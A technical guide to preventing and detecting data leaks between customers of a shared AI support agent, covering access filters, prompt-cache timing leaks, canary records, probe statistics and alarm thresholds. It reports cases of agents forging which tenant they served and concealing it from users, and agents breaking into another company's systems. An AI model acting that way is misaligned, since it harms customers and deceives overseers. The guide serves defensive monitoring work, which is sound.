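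The zeros are close to what the design guarantees. If every document is labeled correctly and the search removes those labeled for other customers, nothing can get through. The test mostly confirms that the filter worked as intended. It doesn't cover wrong labels or identities, because Arceo and Narsing assumed both were correct and used a simple mock login. It also excludes timing leaks and anything the model learned in training. They were testing their own implementation, built on the open-source framework OGX.

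The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, compared with three to seven seconds for the model's response through an outside provider. Running the loop on the server added about three seconds. The client version with checks leaked nothing either, but a tenant who controls the client could change it to skip the checked search. The operator already has protection against this if all the tenants' requests go through software that the operator controls, as with the support agent.

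Whether the filter applies during the search or afterwards also matters. In one test, Arceo and Narsing filtered the results after the search. With 100 pieces of text in the collection, the tenant's own relevant text always appeared in the top five results. With 50,000, it appeared there 0.2% of the time, because other tenants' text filled the initial results before the filter removed it.

Suppose the support agent's search fetches the 25 best matches about refunds, and each is equally likely to come from any of the 50 shops. About 60% of the time (0.98²⁵), none will belong to shop 17. Filtering after the search will then leave nothing, and the agent may say that the shop has no refund policy. No data leaks, but a developer who sees so many empty searches might be tempted to remove the filter. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid the problem.

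### Leaks that contain no customer records

Response times can leak one customer's data to another even when documents have access checks. Model providers use prompt caching, which saves the intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way, so the later response starts sooner. If two customers share the cache, one can send a guess at the other's prompt and learn from a fast response that the other recently sent the same text.

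In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. To check whether customers shared a cache, the researchers sent a prompt of random letters from one account and a prompt with the same first 95% from another. They compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache across unrelated customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

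The researchers couldn't reconstruct whole prompts in practice. They would have had to guess one token at a time, and they couldn't reliably detect one more matching token. Each guess also entered the cache, which spoiled later measurements. An attacker who knows a prompt's template and needs only a missing name might find it easier.

An intermediary can undo a provider's isolation between accounts. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), a later test run in November and December 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. It found no sharing of cached text between accounts that contacted the providers directly, but found sharing at all three when requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards them under its own account. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests from a second account matched the first account's cached text, while at Groq every request with a reported cached-token count did.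 The sharing disappeared when OpenRouter's users supplied their own provider credentials.

The support agent's operator is in OpenRouter's position because it sends all 50 shops' requests from one account. Providers now offer some ways to separate such requests. OpenAI doesn't share caches between organisations, and it recommends a different cache key for each customer to help prevent this kind of guessing. Fahey warned that the key only influenced which server handled a request and didn't guarantee separation. OpenAI's current guide describes the key as separating cache reuse between groups, but nobody appears to have tested this independently.

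Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes separate caches for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. This applies on Anthropic's API, its platform on Amazon Web Services, and Microsoft Foundry. On Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock, caches are separated only by organisation. An operator who relied on workspaces to separate caches would lose that separation by moving to either platform.

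Giving each shop its own cache costs more than sharing one. Suppose the shops use the same long instructions and each run makes three model calls. At OpenAI's usual rates for recent models, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it costs 0.1 times. With one busy cache for all shops, the instructions for each run cost 0.3 times (3 × 0.1) what they would cost in a single uncached call. A shop with ten runs over an eight-hour day has one every 48 minutes, so its own cache may expire between runs, since the default lifetime is 30 minutes. The instructions for each run would then cost 1.45 times the single-call price (1.25 + 0.1 + 0.1), almost five times as much as with the shared cache but less than half of the 3.0 without caching.

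For the support agent, the risk may not justify that cost. A shopper can't control the beginning of the prompt and sees only the total response time, which includes tool calls and approvals. The risk would be greater if shops could send their own prompts or see how many tokens came from the cache.

Totals and averages can also leak data. Suppose shop 17 asks how its refunds compare with those of similar shops, and the agent replies that the two shops in its category refunded an average of $4,500 last month. Shop 17 knows it refunded $3,000, so the other shop must have refunded $6,000. A minimum group size prevents this calculation, but an employee could still compare two large groups. If ten shops refunded $40,000 and nine of them refunded $34,000, the tenth refunded $6,000. An agent makes such comparisons easy because it can calculate a total for any group a user describes. The operator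 can restrict the agent to a few fixed groups that don't overlap.

### The privacy of traces

The trace store needs especially strict controls because it holds copies of data from every other part of the system. A missing filter in document search exposes a few documents at a time. If the operator keeps full traces for 90 days, the same fault in the trace store could expose messages, addresses and orders from 45,000 runs. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) proposes a separate leakage rate for shared logging systems, but its main test covers only data that an attacker can extract by prompting the model.

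Deleting all the traces would make leaks harder to investigate. Asana's customers could request logs to check whether their data had reached another account, and after the incident UpGuard advised logging everything. The operator can keep enough for an investigation without keeping all the text. For each tool call, a long-term log can record the run, the shop, and the identifiers and owners of the records returned. The operator can put the text in a separate store for each shop and delete it sooner.

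The people and models that analyse traces need the same restrictions. For instance, if a model labels corrections for several shops in one prompt, it may include a detail from one shop's conversation in another shop's report. Processing each shop separately avoids this.

### Testing whether the controls hold

Monitoring can test whether access checks work, but it can't replace them, because the agent may already have shown a customer the data by the time monitoring detects a leak. The simplest test compares the shop in each run with the owner of every record the agent reads. At 4,000 tool results a day, software can check all of them. There should be no mismatches, so even one calls for an investigation. OpenAI added a similar check after the 2023 fault, to confirm that data from its cache belonged to the user who requested it.

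The comparison fails if the labels are wrong. If someone uploads shop 23's price list to shop 17's folder, the list's recorded owner will match any shop 17 run that reads it. The same happens if the software mistakes a shop 17 customer for one of shop 23's. The operator can catch a wrong identity by checking it against independent evidence, such as the address of the web page where the shopper opened the chat. Canary records can reveal some mislabelled data because the operator recognises them by their content.

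The operator should also count how often the access checks refuse a request or remove a result. A fall in that count is as ambiguous as a fall in the denial rate, but the operator can check that the access checks are still running by sending a test request for another shop's record.

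## How do canary records detect leaks between customers, and what does it mean when none is found?

A canary record is a unique, made-up record that the operator places in one tenant's data and that should never appear in another tenant's session. If shop 23's canary appears while the agent is working for shop 17, data has crossed between the shops. This check doesn't rely on owner labels, so it can catch some leaks that the operator would miss by comparing each record's owner label with the shop in the run. That comparison fails if the label is wrong or if the agent has copied the record's text somewhere without the label.

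### From honeytokens to canary records

The idea comes from honeytokens, which are fake records or logins that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Augusto Paes de Barros suggested the name in February 2003 in a message to a security mailing list, and Spitzner forwarded the message to another list (*HoneyTokens*, 2003). In April, Spitzner proposed putting worthless numbers in databases, because some organisations had taken weeks or months to discover that someone had stolen their data (*Honeytokens and detection*, 2003).

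Symantec's guide (2003) includes several examples. A hospital can add a medical record for an invented patient called John F. Kennedy. Nobody needs that record to treat a patient, so an employee who opens it is probably snooping. A company can also plant a fake email in each executive's mailbox, with a different login to a decoy server in each email. If someone tries one of the logins, the company knows whose mail the intruder has read.

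Like those logins, each canary record is unique, so it identifies where the data came from. But the support agent may properly read shop 23's canary whenever it works for shop 23, so the canary is a warning only when it appears in another shop's session.

The word "canary" has other meanings. In a canary release, a company first gives a new version of its software to a small share of users. *Canary Tokens for LLMs*, an unsigned reference page, describes a secret string placed in an agent's standing instructions to detect when the agent reveals them. If all 50 shops share the same instructions, that string can't show whose data has leaked. A dataset's owner can also plant marks in it to detect whether someone has trained a model on it, as in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026).

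### A canary and its detection rule

The support agent's operator needs a separate canary for each shop in each data store. There are five data stores (documents, orders, long-term memory, saved answers and traces), so the operator needs 250 canaries for 50 shops. This canary is in the documents of shop 23, which sells medical supplies.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record identifier | `doc-70418` |
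| Owner label | Shop 23 |
| Title | Returning a Velmora heating pad |
| Text | To return a Velmora heating pad, quote code TQ7K-9MXD-R4WB. Refunds on Velmora products take 19 working days. |

The product, the code and the refund period are all invented. The detection rule looks for the identifier and the code:

```
IF    a run contains doc-70418 or TQ7K-9MXD-R4WB
AND   the run's shop is not shop 23
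AND   the register lists no exception for this reader
THEN  raise an alert with the run, the step and the place of the match
```

The register is the operator's list of canaries. For each canary, it records the identifier, the code, the true owner, the store where it was planted, the date it was planted and anyone else allowed to read that canary. The operator has to keep the register where neither the agent nor ordinary staff can read it. A thief who had the register could avoid every canary, and an agent that read it while working for shop 17 would set off alerts for all 245 canaries that belong to other shops.

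The rule takes the canary's owner from the register, not from the record's label, so it can detect a wrong label. If an import job files some of shop 23's documents, including its canary, under shop 17, the rule raises an alert when shop 17's agent reads the canary.

To work, the canary has to go through the same process as real data. If the operator writes it directly into the database with a perfect label, it bypasses the import job. Patel (2026), who runs a company that sells security tests, plants canaries through the application's normal upload function. To plant one in long-term memory, the operator can pose as a shopper and mention the code in a conversation. To plant one in saved answers, it can use shop 23's account to ask a question whose answer contains the code. The conversation and the question also leave canaries in the traces.

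### Making the canary findable

A canary can reveal a leak only if the faulty component picks it up. Search engines rank documents by relevance, so a document containing only a random code would rarely appear in the results. *ContextLeak* (2025), a method for auditing leaks of private examples in prompts, used three kinds of canary: 64 random hexadecimal digits, false statements such as "The sun rises in the west", and strings of 16 rare word fragments. These canaries are easy to recognise, but a search engine wouldn't return any of them for a shopper's question about refunds.

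Canaries should instead resemble the data around them. *PHANTOM* (2026) does this for fake credentials by fitting them to the organisation that plants them, which makes them convincing to a thief. Shop 23's canary mainly has to appear in search results, so it should use the shop's usual headings and vocabulary and cover a subject that shoppers often ask about.

The operator also needs to check that the canary works. Once a day, software can use shop 23's own account to ask about Velmora returns and confirm that the search finds `doc-70418`. If it doesn't, someone may have deleted the canary, or newer documents may outrank it. In that case, the canary's absence from other shops' sessions doesn't show that shop 23's data is isolated from them.

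### Tracing a leak to its source

The software should look for canaries in search results, tool results, saved answers, final answers and traces. It should also check what the agent sends to its tools, because an agent can pass on data without showing it to the shopper. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) plants fake credentials where an agent can see them. It does not cover credentials sent in structured tool calls, and describes covering them as an important extension.

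Each store's canary has a unique code, so a leaked code shows which store the data came from. The first place the code appears in another store's run suggests how it got there.

| First appearance in shop 17's run | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Search results | The document search has a missing or broken filter |
| Result of `find_order` | The database query leaves out the shop |
| Notes loaded before the first step | The software filed a memory under the wrong shop or shopper |
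| An answer produced without a model call | The answer cache ignores the shop |
| The model's text, with no earlier match | The model learned the text in training, or an unmonitored store supplied it |
| Another shop's trace, returned by a log search | The trace store has no filter for the shop |

If the search fetches documents from every shop and filters them afterwards, the software should look for canaries after the filter. Otherwise, it will raise alerts for records that the filter would have removed.

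The log may also identify the wrong customer. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) gave agents hotel-management tasks and judged leaks from the server's log, never from the agents' accounts. In 12 trials, an agent that could edit files forged the record of which hotel it was working for, read another hotel's data and didn't tell the user. The researchers' first detector checked for a change in the location of that record and found only five of the 12. Checking which hotel was active at each call found all 12. Other agents used a neighbouring trial's session file, and the log attributed what they read to that trial.

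A canary rule has the same weakness. If the software misidentifies a shop 17 shopper as a customer of shop 23, shop 23's canary appears in what looks like a shop 23 run, so the rule raises no alert.

### Why checking the final answer isn't enough

Searching the agent's final answer for the code would miss most ordinary leaks, because the agent paraphrases what it reads. It may turn the canary's 19 working days into "about four weeks" and leave out the code and the product name.

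The closest published test suggests that models very often leave canaries out of their answers, even when the text they were given contains them. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, a system that inserts random strings into every passage a search returns and stops the answer if one appears. Ordinary questions set off an alarm only 0.08 to 0.15% of the time.

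Xie and colleagues consider that low rate a success because they want to catch people who copy a whole collection of documents and let ordinary questions pass. But in a leak between shops, the shopper's question is usually ordinary, so an operator who relied on finding such strings in final answers would miss more than 99.8% of the leaks. The model would probably repeat a meaningful code more often than a random string, especially if the shopper asked how to return a Velmora product, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

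Someone stealing data deliberately can also remove the canary string. CanaryRAG's check of the answer caught 98.2% of plain extraction attempts, but only 51.8% when the attacker told the model to leave out special markers and 23.4% when the attacker had the model disguise its output, for example by encoding or paraphrasing it. Xie and colleagues raised the last two figures to about 95% by running a second request in parallel that asks the model to reproduce the strings. If the model fails to reproduce them, someone has probably told it to leave them out.

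Facts can leak even when a filter blocks copied wording. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removed text matching the source documents. The filter reduced copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

Data can also spread without reaching the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) used canary matching as the first of three methods for finding sensitive data in places where a task didn't require it. In systems with several agents, such data appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs and in internal messages in 68.8%. Counting shared memory as well, 68.9% of runs had a leak somewhere. Checking only final answers would therefore miss about 61% of the runs with a leak. *AgentLeak* reports that such a check misses 41.7%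 of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs (68.9% minus 27.2%). The models date from 2024, and the data stayed within one organisation's system, so these rates don't predict leaks between customers.

Matching document identifiers at retrieval works regardless of how the model words its answer. When the search returns `doc-70418` to a shop 17 run, the software can raise an alert before the model writes anything. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests*, an engineer's blog post, recommends logging the identifier of every retrieved document for this reason. The canary code is still useful where identifiers are lost, such as in saved answers, memory notes and the output of a fine-tuned model.

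### False alarms, side effects and copies

Many alerts will have innocent explanations. A backup job reads every record in every store. Support staff may open several shops' documents in one session, and a company that owns shops 17 and 23 may be entitled to see both. A shopper might copy text from shop 23's chat into a message to shop 17, which would put the code in shop 17's run without any fault in the software. The register can list known exceptions, but each should cover a particular account and task. An exception for "all internal accounts" would hide a leak if the agent used one of those accounts.

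A match may also be a coincidence if the code is too short. Suppose the operator identified a canary only by the number 5583, and each of the agent's 4,000 daily tool results contained five random four-digit numbers. The rule would then raise about two false alerts a day. The 12-character code makes a chance match extremely unlikely.

Even a real match doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. Symantec's guide gives the example of a confused employee who looks in the wrong place. For the support agent, a software fault is the more likely cause.

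The canaries can also cause trouble for their own shops. The agent might tell one of shop 23's shoppers to quote the invented code. Ten invented orders of $84 would add $840 to the shop's sales report. A canary in a list of five search results leaves room for only four real documents.

The operator can prevent most of this by having software log each canary and remove it after the search, before the model sees the results. The search can fetch six documents instead of five to fill the gap. The search itself shouldn't exclude canaries, because they would then be missing from the results even when the search is faulty. Document canaries removed at this stage can't reveal later faults in memory or saved answers, so those stores need their own canaries. Reports should leave out canary orders. The operator should also tell the shops about the canaries in advance, or an employee may delete a strange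 document or complain about it.

The agent can copy canaries that reach the model. If it summarises shop 23's return policies and saves the summary to memory, the document canary's code may end up in both the document store and memory. A later leak from memory would look like a leak from the document search, so the operator should record such copies in the register as they find them. Copies can also remain in another shop's memory or traces after someone has fixed a leak, and they would keep setting off alerts. If the operator replaces the canary after each confirmed leak, they can tell old copies from new leaks.

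### Waiting for a canary to appear

The operator can wait for a fault to expose a canary during ordinary use. This requires little work but may take a long time. Suppose shop 23 has 10,000 records, ten of which are canaries, and a fault puts five of shop 23's records into each leaked answer. If the fault is equally likely to pick any record, each leaked record has a 99.9% chance of being real. The chance that all five are real is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, so each leaked answer has about a 0.5% chance of including a canary.

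The chance of finding no canary in n leaked answers is 0.995ⁿ, so the operator would have a 95% chance of at least one match after about 600 leaked answers. If 1% of the support agent's 500 daily runs leaked, reaching 600 would take 120 days. By then, answers to shoppers would have drawn on shop 23's records about 3,000 times.

The calculation assumes that leaked answers are independent, that the software checks every retrieved record, and that it never misses a canary. The next table changes some of these assumptions.

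| What the operator checks | Chance of an alert per leaked answer | Leaked answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten canaries, at retrieval | 0.5% | 600 |
| 100 canaries, at retrieval | 4.9% | 60 |
| One canary on a popular subject, retrieved for 2% of leaked answers | 2% | 150 |
| Ten canaries, only in the final answer, if the model repeats 0.15% of them | 0.00075% | 400,000 |
| The owner of every record, if all labels are correct | 100% | 1 |

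The least realistic assumption is that every document is equally likely to be retrieved, because searches return some documents far more often than others. The heating pad canary may never appear if nobody asks about anything similar. As the third row shows, one canary on a popular subject can be more likely to reveal a leak than ten chosen at random.

The last row shows why canaries shouldn't replace the check of owner labels. That check catches the first leaked answer when the labels are reliable, and canaries are useful when it fails.

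### Asking for the canary

The operator can find faults sooner with probe queries, which are test questions asked from one tenant's account to try to retrieve another tenant's canary. For example, a tester can log in as a shopper at shop 17 and ask how to return a Velmora heating pad. Probes can also catch cases where the system attributes a question to the wrong shop, because the tester knows which account asked it even if the log entry is wrong.

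The question must not contain the code. Patel's test for fine-tuned models gives the model the first part of a canary and counts any response containing that part as a leak, so a model that only repeated the question would fail.

Suppose testers send 3,000 probes and none returns another shop's canary. If a share p of such probes leaked, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is just under 5% at p = 0.1%, and smaller at higher leak rates. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the leak rate on such queries is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of clean probes gives nearly the same limit.

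This result holds only if the probes are independent, each has the same chance of leaking, and the check recognises every leak. If the check recognised only 80% of leaks, the limit would rise to about 0.125%. Independence is harder to achieve, because if the software always handles a question in the same way, asking it 3,000 times amounts to one test. Testers need to vary the wording, the account, the store and the time.

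The limit is also an average over all the shops. Fifty shops make 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, because data could leak from shop 23 to shop 17 without leaking the other way. So 3,000 probes average only about one per pair. If the testers chose pairs at random, about 720 pairs would get no probe at all. One of those could leak every time without contradicting the result, since a single pair is only 0.04% of all pairs.

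Probing each pair once, in order, would catch a pair that always leaks, provided each probe tests the faulty store. But if a pair leaked 10% of the time, a single probe would miss it nine times out of ten. To show with 95% confidence that a particular pair leaks less than 10% of the time, testers need 29 probes without a leak, or 71,050 for all pairs. Run one after another at three seconds each, these would take about 59 hours.

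How many pairs of shops need testing depends on the fault. If a developer forgets the filter in the document search, every pair leaks, and a handful of probes will show it. Wrong labels or a shared order number may affect only two shops, so probes can find those leaks only by testing every pair.

Testers can sometimes check many pairs of shops with one question. If every shop has a document about returning an invented Velmora product, one question about it from shop 17 could expose any of the other 49 shops' canaries. Fifty questions, one from each shop, would then test the document search once for every pair. This doesn't work for `find_order`, because the tester has to ask for a particular order number.

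Small tests leave much more room for doubt. In one of Baig and colleagues' comparisons, agents leaked nothing in 15 trials, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 20%. They write that "passing n trials bounds a rate and not a possibility". They prefer a design in which the agent has no way to name another tenant and can't alter the record of which tenant it works for. Probes can then be used to find mistakes in how the operator built that design.

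Every probe also needs a control, which is the same question asked from the account that owns the canary. Patel's sample program sends 30 requests across two tenants, five parts of a service and three questions. It counts a response as clean if the other tenant's canary is missing. An error page also lacks the canary, so if both test logins had expired, the program would report zero leaks. Running the control first would expose the problem, because the canary would be missing there too.

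### What a clean result leaves out

A canary can reveal only leaks that carry a record or its text. If shop 17 learns something about shop 23 from the speed of a response, no canary code appears. No code appears either if the agent reports the average refund of two shops, even if the average includes a canary order.

A data store without a canary is also untested, so the operator has to list every place that keeps data between requests, including caches inside software libraries and the monitoring system itself. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* estimates that most teams' lists are half as long as they should be, but it gives no data to support this.

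Finding no canary in a fine-tuned model's output is especially weak evidence against a leak, because the model may not have memorised one invented record among thousands of conversations. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* describes a method that can detect its marks even when they make up less than 5% of the fine-tuning text, but it spreads them over many examples and uses statistical tests. One canary per shop would be a far smaller share of the text.

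Some faults appear only when the system is busy. The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 required someone to cancel a request at the wrong moment, so probes sent one at a time would never have triggered it. To look for such faults, testers can send probes from two shops at once, use overlapping questions and cancel some requests partway through. They should use a copy of the system that contains only invented data, because triggering a leak in the live service could expose a real customer's record.

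Canaries also normally detect only reads, so they may miss an agent that changes an order at the wrong shop. The operator can catch some of these writes by comparing each canary with its original text in the register. An unexplained change suggests that something wrote to the wrong shop's data, although the shop's own staff may have edited the canary.

### How strong is the evidence?

No published study appears to have measured how often canaries catch leaks between customers of a shared agent. The evidence for this method is thin and comes mainly from practitioners' guides such as Patel's and *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests*. Patel says every technique in the guide corresponds to a finding from a real assessment, but doesn't report how many services leaked or how many leaks the canaries missed.

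Most research on canaries and watermarks measures whether someone can detect that a system has used a particular document collection. This was the main measurement in 18 of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed on protecting the collections that models search. It helps a publisher show that another company has copied its documents, but it doesn't show whether shop 17 can read shop 23's documents.

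Most tests of tenant isolation evaluate a barrier, not a method of detecting leaks. Arceo and Narsing recorded 300 probes without a leak for each version with access checks, which by itself shows only that the leak rate on such probes was probably below 1%. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, no attack extracted another tenant's data, but each tenant had its own copy of the model, unlike the support agent's shops.

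Liu and colleagues also cite a test by Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) in which access rules inside the database reduced leaks from 0.2% of queries to zero across 1,000 queries. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.2%, 1,000 independent queries would have produced no leaks about one time in seven.

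## When should a change in these numbers raise an alarm?

The operator needs one kind of alarm for events that should never happen and another for rates that normally vary. If shop 23's canary appears in a shop 17 session, the operator should act the first time it happens. The share of runs that end at the step limit goes up and down every day, so its alarm should go off only when the share moves away from its usual level.

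### Events that need no baseline

For the support agent, a single case of any of the following should raise an alarm: a confirmed canary match, a real record from another shop, a password or key sent to an outside address, or a refund above $100 that nobody approved. Averages hide such cases, because one leak in 500 runs is a rate of 0.2%, which would barely show on a chart.

Checking a canary match against the exceptions in the register should take minutes. The operator can then close off the data store before finding out how the record crossed between shops.

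Missing data can also warrant an alarm. If shop 23's own account can no longer retrieve its canary, or a shop's runs stop reaching the trace store, the operator has lost a measurement and could mistake the missing data for a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Setting a limit for a rate

Judging whether a rate is abnormal requires a baseline, the range of values it takes when nothing is wrong. Suppose an average of 2% of the support agent's 500 daily runs, or 10 runs a day, end at the step limit. If runs are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far daily counts typically fall from that average, is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1 runs.

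Factories have long used control charts, which plot a measure over time and mark the values that should prompt an investigation. The usual limit is three standard deviations (three sigma) from the average. Here the upper limit is 10 + 9.4 = 19.4, so the alarm sounds at 20.

This limit works well for large increases but often misses smaller ones. If the rate doubled to 4%, the expected count would be 20, and the alarm would sound on only 53% of days. If it rose to 3%, the alarm would sound on 12% of days, so the operator would wait about eight days on average for the first alarm.

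False alarms are also more common than the textbook figure, because small counts have a longer upper tail than the normal curve. The actual chance of a daily count reaching 20 is 0.31%, or once in about 320 days. Under a normal curve, a count would exceed the upper three-sigma limit 0.135% of the time, or once in 740 days.

Real counts usually vary more than the formula predicts, because one broken tool or late courier can affect many runs on the same day. If the standard deviation over the last 60 ordinary days was 4.5, a limit of 20 would cause a false alarm about every two months, and the three-sigma limit would be 24. The limit also has to change with the number of runs. On a sale day with 1,500 runs, the operator should expect 30 to end at the step limit and set the alarm at 47.

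The baseline is an estimate. If 200 of the 10,000 runs recorded over twenty days ended at the step limit, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 2.3%. At 2.3%, an alarm set at 20 would sound about every two and a half months even if nothing had changed.

A very low count deserves attention too. If the rate is really 2%, a day with no runs ending at the step limit should occur about once in 24,000 days. It is more likely that someone removed the limit or the software stopped recording why runs ended.

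### Catching a small shift that lasts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, catches small shifts sooner because it carries each day's excess over to the next. For the support agent, the operator could calculate

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 12)

where x_t is today's number of runs ending at the step limit and S_{t−1} is yesterday's sum. The 12 lies between the usual count of 10 and the 15 that the operator wants to detect. On an ordinary day the sum tends to fall, but it can't go below zero. The alarm sounds when it reaches 12.

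Suppose the sum starts at zero and the next four counts are 14, 17, 13 and 16. The sum rises to 2, 7, 8 and then 12, and the alarm sounds on the fourth day, although no single count came near 20. The last day the sum was zero also gives a rough start date for the shift, which the operator can compare with software release dates.

The table gives the approximate average wait for each alarm, assuming that days are independent and the sum starts at zero.

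| True rate | Expected count per day | Daily limit of 20 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 10 | 320 days (false alarm) | About a year (false alarm) |
| 2.5% | 12.5 | 35 days | 14 days |
| 3% | 15 | 8 days | 5 days |
| 4% | 20 | 2 days | 2 days |

The CUSUM has no advantage over the daily limit when the rate doubles, and it can miss a bad day that doesn't repeat. A count of 22 after a quiet week would trigger the daily-limit alarm but raise the CUSUM only to 10. Running both is reasonable for the few measures that matter most.

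Neither chart works for a measure with too little data. The reviewers see about 60 seeded tests a month, so a daily chart of their results would be almost entirely noise.

### The cost of watching everything

Suppose the operator charts 12 measures for each of the 50 shops, and each of the 600 charts has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm per day. The operator would then see an average of about 0.8 false alarms a day (600 × 0.00135), or 24 a month. If the charts were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm on 56% of days. Injection detectors and harmless canary matches would add more false alarms.

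For small shops the problem is worse than this calculation suggests. Each shop has ten runs a day, so the expected number ending at the step limit is 0.2. The three-sigma formula sets the alarm at two, but a shop where nothing is wrong reaches two on 1.6% of days. Across 50 shops, this one measure would produce 0.8 false alarms a day. Twelve measures of equally rare events would produce almost ten.

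The operator can avoid most of these false alarms by charting each measure once across all shops. At the textbook rate, 12 charts would give a false alarm about every two months. A total can hide trouble at a single shop, so each shop still needs its own, much higher alarm threshold. If the alarm sounds only when at least four of a shop's ten daily runs end at the step limit, the 50 shops together would raise a false alarm less than once a year. If half of shop 17's runs began to end at the step limit, the alarm would sound on 83% of days.

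That alarm limit would usually miss a rise from 2% to 10% in the share of one shop's runs that end at the step limit. A monthly count would catch it, because about 30 of 300 runs would end that way instead of the expected six.

Another option is to wait for a second consecutive bad day before alerting anyone. If days were independent, two false alarms in a row on the same chart would occur only about once every two and a half years across all 600 charts. Waiting delays the alert by a day, which is acceptable for step counts but not for leaks.

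The operator should also record what people did about each alarm. If an alarm has sounded ten times and nobody has changed anything in response, the metric belongs in a weekly report instead.

### Resetting the baseline

A baseline describes one version of the agent. A new model, prompt, tool or step limit can make it obsolete, so the operator should mark each change on the charts and start a new baseline.

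But before resetting the baseline, the operator should compare the new rate with the old one and either accept the change or fix its cause. Suppose a new model raises the share of runs ending at the step limit from 2% to 4%. If the software automatically computes a new baseline from the next 20 days, 4% becomes normal and the alarm stops, even if nobody has reviewed the increase.

An alarm that compares the rate with a continuously updated baseline can miss a slow rise. If the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it goes from 2% to 4.6% in half a year. An average of the last 30 days would trail it by only about 0.2 points, a difference of about one run a day, so the alarm might never trigger. The operator can also compare the rate with a fixed reference, such as the rate in the month after the last accepted release.

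### Releasing a change in stages

A staged release avoids much of this guesswork by keeping the old version running as a comparison group. The operator sends a random share of sessions to the new version and the rest to the old one, so a sale or a courier strike affects both groups. Assigning whole sessions prevents the agent from changing versions mid-conversation.

| Share on the new version | Time for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% | Runs on the new version by then | Extra runs ending at the step limit |
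|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 days | 800 | 16 |
| 50% | 4 to 5 days | 1,140 | 23 |

The smaller release takes more than three times as long as an even split to give a result, but it exposes fewer shoppers to a bad version, so it makes sense when the possible harm is serious. An even split gives a result within a week and is reasonable when the worst outcome is a slow answer.

The operator should decide in advance when to compare the groups. An ordinary statistical test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Repeating the test every day for 16 days and stopping at the first positive result raises that chance to over 20%. One confirmed leak is enough to withdraw the new version immediately, without waiting for a scheduled comparison.

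Assigning whole shops instead of sessions may be necessary if the change affects something that a shop's sessions share, such as long-term memory. This makes the comparison much weaker, because five shops on the new version may differ from the other 45 for many reasons besides the change.

### Who may pause the agent

Whoever is on duty should be able to pause the agent without asking for permission. Restarting it can wait until a second person has seen evidence that the cause is gone. Like the access checks, the pause has to work outside the model.

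An operator can pause one tool without stopping the whole agent. If the operator turns off only `issue_refund`, about 25 refund requests an hour will wait during an eight-hour shift, but shoppers can still ask where their orders are. The software should let any payment in progress finish and list the runs that the pause interrupted, so that nobody issues the same refund twice.

OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for its own research after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

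That rule suits a canary match. If the operator applied it to rates, with 0.8 false alarms a day, the operator might pause the support agent several times a week. When a rate raises an alarm, the operator should usually check the cause before pausing anything.

| Measure | Unit | First check | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary or record from another shop | Single event | Exceptions in the register; the shopper's true shop | Close off the data store; save the traces |
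| Secret sent outside | Single event | Destination | Revoke the secret; pause the tool |
| Failed canary control | Single event | Whether the canary still exists | Replace it; repeat recent probes |
| Step-limit endings | Share of runs | Mix of requests, version, tool errors | Fix the tool or restore the old version |
| False claims of success | Share of audited runs declared done | Payment records | Contact the shoppers; check records before the agent replies |
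| Approval rate | Share of human decisions, by type | Rule changes; seeded tests | Shorten shifts or improve the prompt |
| Oldest pending approval | Minutes | Whether a reviewer is on duty | Add a reviewer; refuse expired requests |
| Correction rate | Share of runs | Audit of uncorrected runs | Fix the most common error |
| Denials | Share of sessions, and per action | Flagged content; recent rule changes | Correct the rule, or search other runs for the same text |

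### How long detection took in two 2026 incidents

Two incidents at OpenAI show how much time can pass between an agent's action and a response. Both happened during internal training or evaluation, where the models lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| How OpenAI noticed | An alert about other activity, then matching credentials | A review of past runs |
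| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's technical report says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its data. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity on OpenAI's systems. That activity had played no part in the intrusion. The next day, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of them matched credentials it had already replaced.

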